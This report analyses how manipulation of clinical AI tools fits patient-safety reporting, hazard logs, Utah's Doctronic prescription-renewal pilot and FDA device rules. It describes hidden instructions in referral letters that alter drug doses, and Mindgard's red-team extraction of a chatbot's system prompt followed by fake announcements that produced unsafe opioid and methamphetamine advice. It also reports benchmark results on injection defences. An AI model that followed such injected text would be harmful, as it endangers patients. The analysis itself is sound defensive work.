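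The median delay between an incident and its record is now zero days, down from 20 under the previous system. The service received 804,069 incident reports between January and March 2026. All 205 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, contributed. Only 573 of 6,235 general practices (about 9%) did, although general practices write many of the letters that a hospital summariser processes.

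The national reporting systems accept weaknesses that a tester finds before they affect anyone, which the usual definition of a patient safety event would exclude. LFPSE has a separate category for risks to future patients, with 9,230 entries in the same quarter, and AHRQ's formats have long covered "unsafe conditions". A hospital in either country that discovers its summariser will follow hidden instructions can therefore report it without waiting for a near miss. This removes part of security rules' advantage in acting early, though neither reporting system sets the manufacturer a deadline for a repair.

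A near miss may still get little attention. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* asks staff to grade the harm that occurred, without speculating about what might have happened. Reviewers use the grades to look at the worst incidents first. An attacker's failed first attempt would be among the incidents that caused no physical harm, of which there were 473,479 in the first quarter of 2026.

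Two questions on the English reporting form could help a report of manipulation stand out. InPhase (2022), a software supplier, published the form's questions to help hospitals switch to the new service. One asks how concerned the reporter is, including how far others may be unaware of the issue, and another asks about an imminent risk of severe harm or death. A pharmacist who suspected a doctored letter could use both, but probably wouldn't if they assumed that the model had just made an error.

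### Hazard logs and clinical safety officers

England also requires safety work before a tool goes live. Two standards apply to health IT systems, including electronic records and decision support software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the products. The current versions also cover medical devices, so here too the hospital's duty does not depend on whether the tool is legally a medical device.

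Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, to oversee and sign off the risk assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide three documents as proof of compliance: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The hazard log is a running list of ways the product could hurt patients, with the controls for each. Under DCB0160, a hospital that adopts the product has its own safety officer and hazard log.

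A hospital's entry for the summariser might look like this hypothetical one:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A summary states the wrong dose of a patient's drug |
| Effect on the patient | Overdose, or a dose too small to work |
| Possible causes | Hallucination; a misread scan; an instruction hidden in a letter; a false entry in the drug library |
| Existing control | A pharmacist checks the order |
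| Proposed control | The software takes doses only from the structured medication list |

The entry lists manipulation alongside accidental causes of the same injury. The proposed control works against several of these causes, so the hospital can adopt it without knowing which is most common. Rating the hazard is harder, because the standards' guidance combines severity with likelihood, and the FDA considers the likelihood of an attack impossible to calculate. A safety officer might rate the likelihood "very low" simply because no hospital had reported a doctored letter.

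The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, and NHS England is reviewing them. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and every group identified AI governance as a critical gap, according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The groups also found cybersecurity inadequately covered, according to NHS England's public consultation questionnaire. In the questionnaire, NHS England asks which cyber risks need clinical assurance, and one option is a breach in which "data is changed, accuracy is lost". A hidden instruction that alters a summary comes close to that description, although it changes only the model's account of the chart data.

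The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS page for DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management*, and the 2018 versions of the standards appear to remain in force. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" these standards, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, and future revisions will probably carry a duty to comply that can extend to IT suppliers. The groups also found that work on the standards sometimes felt disconnected from other patient safety work. A hospital's hazard log could therefore list hidden instructions as a cause even if the team reading its incident reports had never heard of such instructions.

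### What the forms ask about AI and manipulation

Neither national system has a clear place for manipulation. Version 5 of the English question list, as published by InPhase, has questions about how "IT systems or software" were involved, what was wrong with them, and how people's actions differed from what others expected. None mentions AI or deliberate interference. Trusts are moving to version 6, but version 5 still accounted for more than 80% of incidents from trusts and primary care in early 2026.

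Clive Flashman, who helped set up England's first national reporting system and now works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, made the same complaint at a 2026 conference. According to RLDatix's *AI and Patient Safety*, he said LFPSE files AI incidents as generic "IT issues", alongside broken laptops and failed servers. RLDatix sells incident-reporting software, so it has an interest in new categories, but LFPSE's published questions support his claim. A hospital can add a local question about AI, but its software won't upload the answer to the national service.

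In the United States, AHRQ's Common Formats for hospitals cover software under a form for a "Device or Medical/Surgical Supply including Health Information Technology (HIT) Device". PSQH's *AHRQ Develops Common Formats* announced this form years before hospitals used language models. It does not distinguish AI from older software, or manipulation from malfunction. An analyst looking for AI events would have to search the reporters' own descriptions, and would miss any that called the tool "the computer". In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), Matthew Taylor of Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority began exploring that state's event database for signs of AI involvement.

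ECRI has gone further than either national system. In August 2026 it added an explicit pathway for suspected AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. The pathway covers incorrect outputs and "unsafe AI behavior", including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. It could accept a report of a manipulated summary, but ECRI's announcement doesn't mention attacks.

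If the reporting form had a box marked "deliberate manipulation", a ward nurse would have to decide something that might take a forensic investigator weeks to establish. A better form would let staff record whether AI produced or changed the information, what documents the model had processed, and whether anyone had saved those documents.

### What the Joint Commission recommends

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They say hospitals should treat harm and near misses involving AI "like patient safety events". Staff should record them in the internal incident system and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization (PSO). If the AI is a regulated device, the hospital should also report through the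 FDA's channels.

This is the clearest institutional support for the patient safety view, and it doesn't require hospitals to choose between the two classifications. However, Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary reporting partly for political reasons. They hope it will reduce the need for new regulation, which they think could stifle innovation. Someone who doubts that hospitals report enough voluntarily will find this a weak argument.

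The guidance also doesn't specifically cover manipulation. Its examples of AI events are unsafe recommendations, a drop in performance after an update and biased outputs. A separate part on security mostly covers theft and misuse of data, and recommends encryption, access controls and vulnerability scans. None of these would stop the referral letter, because authorised staff receive it through the normal route. A hospital could follow both parts and still have nobody checking for hidden instructions.

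In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. In its announcement, which 24x7 Magazine reported, the Commission called responsible AI use a patient safety issue as well as a technology issue. The programme certifies hospitals' governance and monitoring but does not assess individual products.

### The Synnovis attack as a precedent

A patient safety investigation has already examined a major cyberattack. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, with ransomware (software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment). Hospitals postponed 1,710 planned procedures, and the disruption affected 10,152 outpatient appointments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*.

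Early reports of the Synnovis cyber attack recorded no serious harm. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported that by January 2025 the count had risen to at least two cases of long-term or permanent damage, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm. Later totals included nearly 600 patient safety incidents linked to the attack, with 170 cases of harm.

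In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust disclosed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds* reports that the trust's "patient safety incident investigation" found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, and that the trust shared the findings with the family. Claims Journal (2025) describes the case as the first in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

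In September 2020, a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, led an ambulance to take a woman elsewhere, and she died. *Ransomware*, from the British security think tank RUSI, uses the case to show how contentious it is to prove that an attack killed someone. Prosecutors eventually dropped their homicide inquiry because they couldn't establish that the delay had caused her death. A safety investigation has the easier task of identifying what contributed to a death, so King's could reach a finding and learn from it without proving that the patient would otherwise have lived.

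A separate security investigation into the stolen data took more than a year, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*, and the safety findings did not have to wait for it. Hospitals could handle a manipulated summary the same way, with one team examining the patient's care while another traces the letter.

The Synnovis attack is a weaker guide to how staff would discover manipulation. Everyone on the affected wards knew that the laboratory's systems were down and could link a late result to the attack, but a doctored letter would cause no outage to alert them. Early reports omitted the two cases of severe damage even though staff knew that an attack was under way, and damage from an attack they hadn't noticed would be much harder to count.

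### Hospitals miss about half of harm

The strongest evidence against relying on incident systems comes from a July 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals knew about harm events that reviewers had already identified among hospitalised Medicare patients. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The patients had left hospital in October 2018, so the figure may not describe current practice.

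Staff often did not regard an event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Surveillance systems were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often found the events they did capture by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time monitoring (40%). This weakens the claim that hospitals can rely on an alert nurse to file a report.

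Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information. If those 48 were typical, hospitals investigated roughly 18% of all harm events, captured or not. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals reported few captured events to outside authorities. Even when falls caused major injury and a hospital stay, nursing homes failed to report 43% of them, according to a study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

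A defender can reply that a warning system doesn't need to catch every case. If an attacker harms one patient at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital independently has an 18% chance of investigating, the chance that at least one investigates is about 86%. For a single targeted patient, the chance is still 18%, and an investigator might mistake the attack for a hallucination. The reply is therefore stronger for a poisoned drug library, which could affect many hospitals, than for one malicious letter.

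Record reviews offer some protection because the reviewer starts from the injury. Someone who finds an unexplained bleed can work back to the warfarin dose, then to the summary and the letter, without first suspecting an attack. Device reports also have large gaps, so reporting manipulation only to the FDA would not avoid the problem. Capturing more events seems to depend mostly on hospitals and their overseers, and progress there is slow. The inspector general recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize the Medicare rule that holds hospitals accountable for harm, but closed the recommendation unimplemented in November 2025.

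### Staff cannot report what they cannot see

Staff may not report manipulation because they don't know it has happened, whereas an unreported fall is usually one that someone failed to record. The doctor sees a plausible dose in a fluent summary and, if the patient deteriorates, may attribute the decline to the underlying disease. Flashman says that people do not always recognise AI as the direct cause of harm.

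A recent survey suggests that this uncertainty is common. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Of these, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. In answer to a different question, 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and doesn't show how many of the errors were deliberate, but these respondents have more practice at spotting safety problems than most clinicians.

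Still, a report can be useful even when the reporter is wrong about the cause. The pharmacist only needs to write that the summary and the medication list disagree. Somebody else can look for the hidden line later, if the evidence still exists. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) lists what such a report should contain, including the product and its version, the state of the input, the output, what the user did with it and what happened next.

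The input is the most important item in a report of manipulation, and the one a busy clinician is least able to supply. The summariser's software would have to save the full prompt and attach it, or at least a reference to it, when someone clicked a button to report a problem. Even then, nobody could tell from the reports how often the problem occurs, because they rarely include the number of summaries the tool produced.

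Hospitals could also look for problems without waiting for reports, for example by comparing a sample of summaries with the original charts each week. In England, this would be up to local NHS bodies. A health minister told Parliament in March 2026 that they are responsible for monitoring, and that the government had made no single central assessment of support for AI tools after deployment (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026).

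### Confidential reports and deliberate crimes

Patient safety reporting depends on a promise that staff won't be punished for admitting honest mistakes. That promise can also apply to manipulation, although critics can fairly question whether it suits an event that someone caused deliberately. A doctor who trusted a summary made false by a hidden instruction deserves protection as much as one who misread a label. The promise doesn't cover the person who hid the instruction, so a hospital can avoid blaming its staff while helping the police find the attacker.

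Secrecy about the event itself is a more serious worry, because if a hospital puts its analysis into a privileged PSO file, other hospitals may continue to process letters from the same source. However, a useful warning would describe the product, the type of document and how the instruction works, and would rarely need to name the hospital or patient. ECRI already issues hazard reports to manufacturers, providers and regulators while keeping its reporting channel confidential. The 2005 act also lets a hospital disclose privileged material to the FDA about a product the agency regulates.

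Deciding how much detail to share is harder. Patient safety teams tend to spread a lesson as widely as possible, whereas security researchers often withhold the working details of an exploit until the manufacturer has a fix. A bulletin that printed the hidden line would help hospitals search their records, but it would also help other attackers copy it. PSOs would need to adopt coordinated disclosure, telling the manufacturer first and giving hospitals interim precautions that don't reveal the attack.

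The privilege is less of an obstacle to a criminal case than it may appear. It doesn't cover the original letter and chart. A hospital can give privileged material to the police if it reasonably believes that a crime has occurred and that they need the material to enforce the law. A court can also examine the material privately and then admit it in a criminal trial if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

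Well-meaning staff are probably a greater danger to the evidence. A nurse or doctor who finds a wrong dose will want to correct the summary immediately, and a clerk may replace the faulty letter with a clean copy. Meanwhile, the vendor's logs may expire. A hospital that files manipulation as a patient safety event therefore needs a step that falls and most medication errors don't require. After making the patient safe, staff should save the original file, the full prompt, the output and the model's version before anyone changes the record.

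## The case that system design, not the chatbot's words, decides the risk

Some developers and officials believe the risk from a manipulated output depends on what the surrounding software allows it to do. They don't consider the output a safety problem in itself, and they point out that almost anyone can get a language model to produce a false sentence. In their view, a wrong dose in a chat window hurts nobody if it can't lead to a prescription. They see vulnerability to jailbreaks as a known property of chatbots and would judge a product by the limits around the model.

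Utah's prescription renewal pilot is a good test of this view because, within weeks of the pilot's launch, a security firm manipulated the public chatbot of the company behind it.

### How the Utah pilot works

Utah announced in January 2026 that Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension, and Doctronic accepted safeguards in return.

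The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes how a renewal works:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture.
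3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the request goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that the drug calls for.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if they conflict, a doctor takes over.

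The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. It can renew only the drugs on a fixed list, which had 192 entries when the parties signed. The list excludes warfarin, the drug in the referral case, but includes the newer anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and they or the patient can ask for a doctor.

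Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must tell the state every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any adverse health outcome it learns of. The reporting terms don't mention attempted manipulation or newly found vulnerabilities, although the state can ask for more information and can end the agreement at any time. Unlike other telehealth providers, Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record available to each patient, but it does have to log every decision point. Investigators of a manipulated renewal would therefore have those logs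 to examine.

### What Mindgard got the public chatbot to produce

In January 2026, Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which gives free health information to anyone who visits the website. The testers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then fed it fake regulatory announcements. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and said that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard said Doctronic's systems were among the easiest he had ever broken.

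Mindgard did not test the system that renews prescriptions in Utah, and nobody reported harm to a patient. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in showing that medical chatbots need testing. Still, Doctronic's executives accept that the testers got the chatbot to generate unsafe text.

Mindgard says it reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and got an automated reply two days later that the issue was resolved. On 27 January it told the company that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed that ticket too, two days later. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company welcomes responsible disclosure and runs its own adversarial tests, but the automated reply suggests that the first report may not have reached anyone able to assess it.

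This matters for the design argument. A company that relies on safeguards around a weak model needs someone to ask, each time a new attack appears, whether the safeguards would stop it. Manufacturers of cyber devices must have a process for receiving such reports. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, as reported by Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

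### How Doctronic and the state replied

Pavelle's main defence was that the chatbot's text "doesn't authorize a prescription". In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he said the Utah system is structurally different from the one Mindgard tested. By his account, it takes medications from the patient's records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases and passes anomalies to a doctor. He added that the manipulation lasted one session and didn't affect other users. If the system works as he describes, the OxyContin answer could not have produced a renewal, because Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes.

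The two companies agree about the underlying flaw. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, attributed it to language models in general and said he wasn't particularly surprised to find it at Doctronic. He was more worried that it was present in a service people use for medical advice. He said Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that the separate Utah system existed.

State officials sided with Doctronic, saying they had known about such risks before the launch and had designed the pilot with several layers of protection for that reason. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and concluded that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". Doctors were still approving every renewal at that point, so these results are little evidence of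 how the AI would perform alone.

Mindgard's test never reached the Utah safeguards, so it cannot show whether they work. The evidence for them consists of the agreement, the company's description and the state's own review. Outside testers would need access to the renewal system itself to learn more.

### Containment measures and what each one stops

A fixed drug list is the simplest safeguard, but it has to be enforced outside the model. A user may talk the model out of an instruction to renew only certain drugs, but rewording a request achieves nothing if a separate program checks it against the list before anything goes to the pharmacy. Pavelle says Doctronic's code checks requests this way.

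The list cannot protect a patient from a drug that is on it. Apixaban that was safe for a patient six months ago could be dangerous now if the patient has since developed a bleeding ulcer. Pavelle doubts that many people would manipulate the system to obtain listed drugs, since he knows of no large black market for statins. That is a fair point about statins, but the original list also included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. He also hopes to add GLP-1 drugs, which many people want for weight loss, and each drug added gives someone a new reason to manipulate the system.

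Checks against outside databases protect the dose. If a patient submits a doctored photograph of a pill bottle, or one with instructions for the model hidden in the image, the Surescripts record should reveal the mismatch. Doctronic also checks for drug interactions through First Databank, a commercial drug reference. But the data behind these checks can be incomplete or out of date. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office calls Surescripts a fill record, not the clinical narrative in a full health record. A drug may still look active there after a doctor has stopped it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who made the same criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient could get past such rules without a technical attack by hiding a new symptom, although this might also fool a doctor.

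Least privilege means giving a model only the data and functions that its task requires. Goh and colleagues recommend a separate authorisation gate that checks every action the model requests against a list of permitted actions and blocks any that are not on it. A renewal system with no function for changing doses cannot change one, however it is manipulated. In the referral case, a summariser with read-only access could not alter the warfarin order, but it could still put the wrong dose in the summary.

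Goh and colleagues want a clinician to approve any action that is too important to leave to a gate. In their example, a discharge assistant prepares medication changes but cannot update the medication list until a clinician agrees. This stops a manipulated action only if the clinician notices the problem, and experiments have tested whether clinicians do. Timing also matters. In the Utah pilot's first phase, a review can stop a bad renewal, but in the second phase it may come after the patient has taken the drug. In the third phase, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals.

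The remaining measure is to separate instructions from data, though David C doubts anyone will ever do this completely inside a language model. Developers also shouldn't depend on keeping the system's instructions secret. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a multi-turn attack raised the average success rate in extracting those instructions from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models.

### How well defences work in tests

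Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared seven existing defences on 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In each patient's record, they inserted one passage arguing for a wrong answer, using eight kinds of attack in turn. Two kinds were instructions to the model, and the other six were attempts to persuade it, for example by citing an invented study or the consensus of a specialist team. The attack success rate was the share of questions that a system answered correctly without the attack but answered with the attacker's choice when attacked.

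The table gives results for MDAgents running on two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. MDAgents is a research system that assigns harder cases to a team of AI "clinicians".

| Defence | How it works | Success rate, Qwen | Success rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Tells the model to beware of injected text | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
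| Delimiters | Marks where the data begin and end | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Flags suspicious records, which then get no answer | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | Flags suspicious records, which then get no answer | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | Finds injected text and removes it | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Uses a version of Llama trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
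| The new method | Checks clinical judgments against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Delimiters, which are meant to separate instructions from data, made no useful difference. Most of the attacks contained no instruction to separate. A note citing expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with the best existing defence against it. Letting several AI clinicians discuss the case didn't reliably help either, since they had all received the same injected passage.

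Sakib and colleagues noticed that even after following an injected passage, a model rejected it 84–89% of the time when asked to compare it with the patient's findings. Their new defence makes this comparison routinely. One model sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A second model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If so, it tests each judgment against the findings and deletes those that fail, and the system answers again. In one case, an injected note recommended only reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV. The defence removed the note, and the system went back to recommending preventive treatment.

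This defence was much weaker against persistent attackers. When attackers could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, they succeeded 27–35% of the time, compared with 54–84% without the defence. In a test resembling a poisoned library, where unsafe recommendations were planted in retrieved documents, the defence cut harmful answers from 154 to 82 out of 582.

The defence also makes true notes less useful. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but accuracy was only 52% with it on. The checking model had deleted correct advice that it couldn't confirm.

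The method would probably catch the hidden line in the referral letter if it were worded as an instruction. If the line instead stated a false warfarin dose as part of the patient's history, the software might accept it as a finding. Sakib and colleagues say that altered findings, such as a changed laboratory value, need checking at their source. Their tests used exam questions, which are shorter and tidier than real charts, and commercial models may respond differently.

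These results favour relying on system design over trying to make the model itself resistant. An attacker who can keep trying will sometimes get past a filter, but rewording a prompt cannot add OxyContin to a drug list that separate code enforces. The experiments did not test drug lists or permission limits, so the advantage of these controls is inferred from how such software works.

### What the pilot has reported

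In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after the launch, and they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Officials refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) justified the refusal by noting that a doctor still reviewed every decision, a reason that will no longer apply when the first phase ends.

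The state tightened the rules in May. In a memorandum, it called for removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and for asking questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Deleting that clause follows from the design view, since a company that asks people to trust its design should be held responsible when that design fails.

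The office decided not to require access to a full health record, partly because it assumed the drug list excluded anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that Nonalgorithmic names among those needing blood tests for safe use. In the same memorandum, the office also asked for a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. The list therefore limited the risk less than the office assumed.

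Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review the recommendation agreed 91% of the time. Either the first or a second doctor agreed 97% of the time. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. By the end of September, the pilot had received 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 cases, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

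Utah has set a stricter standard for a second renewal pilot, run by Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of benchmark but sets no pass mark. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's thresholds.

The American College of Physicians warned that agreement rates do not by themselves show that a tool is safe to use independently. They are even weaker evidence that a tool resists manipulation, because the doctors were presumably reviewing ordinary requests. A system that agreed with doctors on every honest request could still approve every dishonest one. To show that the safeguards work, Doctronic or the state would have to publish the results of attacks on the renewal system, including how many attempts ended in a renewal that a doctor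 would have refused.

### Where the text itself can do harm

The design view is weaker when the product's main output is text for someone to act on, such as a clinical note. According to Axios, Mindgard argued that a malicious user could influence medical summaries as well as refill recommendations. After the session ends, a note generated from it can go to a doctor and stay in the record, where another model may later process it.

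A manipulated note also weakens the safeguard of passing difficult cases to a human. If the doctor relies mainly on the AI's account of the conversation, an attacker who controls that account may influence the decision. Pavelle replies that controlled substances remain off limits whatever a note contains. This protects against the OxyContin example, but not against a note that leaves out a patient's bleeding or falsely records a normal kidney test. A better design would show the doctor the original conversation and the outside prescription record next to the summary.

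Advice to patients has no later check. If a chatbot tells someone to stop taking an anticoagulant, they can stop without a pharmacist's approval, and no drug list applies. The public chatbot that Mindgard tested advises patients directly, so the safeguards Pavelle described for Utah don't protect its users. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said the service had handled more than 14 million chats and was anonymous by default.

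Doctronic has protections there. Its other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told MedCity News that a second AI layer monitors conversations for risky behaviour and emergencies, and that doctors wrote the guidelines the chatbot relies on. He said these limit the risk for normal users who aren't trying to mislead the system. Mindgard's testers were trying to mislead it, and someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually knows that its answers are no longer ordinary advice. The greater danger to normal users is an indirect injection, for example in a web page or document that a patient asks a chatbot to explain.

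### Delay and missed medication

Doctronic and the state also argue that extra safeguards can hurt patients by keeping them from their drugs. "People die every year because they can't get their medications," Oskowitz said. The Utah office cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for a first appointment with a new doctor, while the AI can handle an eligible request in minutes.

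The harm is real, but the estimate covers every reason for missing medication, including side effects and forgetting. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to cost and other difficulties in getting a prescription. Some patients who run out can already get an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, which Utah lets pharmacists dispense without reaching the doctor. In the spring, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

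The argument about delay also applies to some safeguards much more than others. Waiting for a doctor takes time, and doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious. But a program can check a drug against a list, or a dose against a prescription record, almost instantly. The danger of delay may justify less review by doctors once the renewal system's automatic limits have withstood attacks, but it doesn't justify loosening those limits.

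## Which clinical AI tools the device rules reach

If Doctronic is right that its renewal system is a form of medical practice, the FDA's security rules don't apply to it, however easily someone could manipulate it. Other vendors' clinical language models may be outside those rules for different reasons. The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. One product can combine functions that meet the definition with others that don't.

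### The exemption for clinical decision support

Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
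2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. Its maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

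The FDA interprets these criteria, with dozens of examples, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

Two other examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on what the doctor sees. In both, the software ranks approved treatments by comparing the patient with a database of clinical studies. The FDA exempts the cancer software, which gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. It treats the depression software as a device because the doctor gets neither.

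All four criteria depend on what the maker intends, not on how easily an outsider could change the output, so a summariser that follows hidden instructions can be exempt from the device rules.

The review criterion offers some protection. The FDA recommends that exempt software alert the doctor to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. If a summariser also linked each dose to its source, a doctor who followed the link in the referral case would not find the dose in the visible letter. A forged guideline is harder to catch this way because the recommendation would match the source it cites.

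### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The agency didn't seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

The biggest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA considered such software a device because it didn't offer the doctor a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

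Under enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for software that is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw this discretion later. Until then, the vendor has little reason to apply for marketing authorisation, and section 524B imposes its security duties only on companies that apply.

Time-critical software remains a device. The FDA reasons that a doctor who must act urgently has too little time to review a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The new version moves most of this reasoning from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, which changes little in practice. Sepsis alarms and tools that predict a cardiovascular event within 24 hours are still devices. A tool that predicts "future" cardiovascular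 events can benefit from enforcement discretion, but the FDA doesn't say how far in the future those events must be.

The FDA also relaxed its advice on what vendors should disclose to allow independent review. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 version virtually impossible to satisfy. A vendor can now summarise its general approach at a level of detail that suits the user. The vendor should still describe the data and validation studies behind the product, which may be difficult if another company trained the model.

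The law firm Covington found no fundamental deregulatory shift in the FDA's revised guidance, since many existing policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Their concern seems justified for adversarial manipulation, because a doctor who gets only one recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, and the FDA has now chosen not to supervise many tools that give only one.

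### Five tools under the US rules

The FDA's examples don't mention language models, so the answers below are interpretations of its guidance.

| Tool | Likely US status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that drafts notes | Probably not a device | It suggests diagnoses or treatments of its own |
| Record summariser | Probably exempt | It analyses scans or waveforms, or supports urgent decisions |
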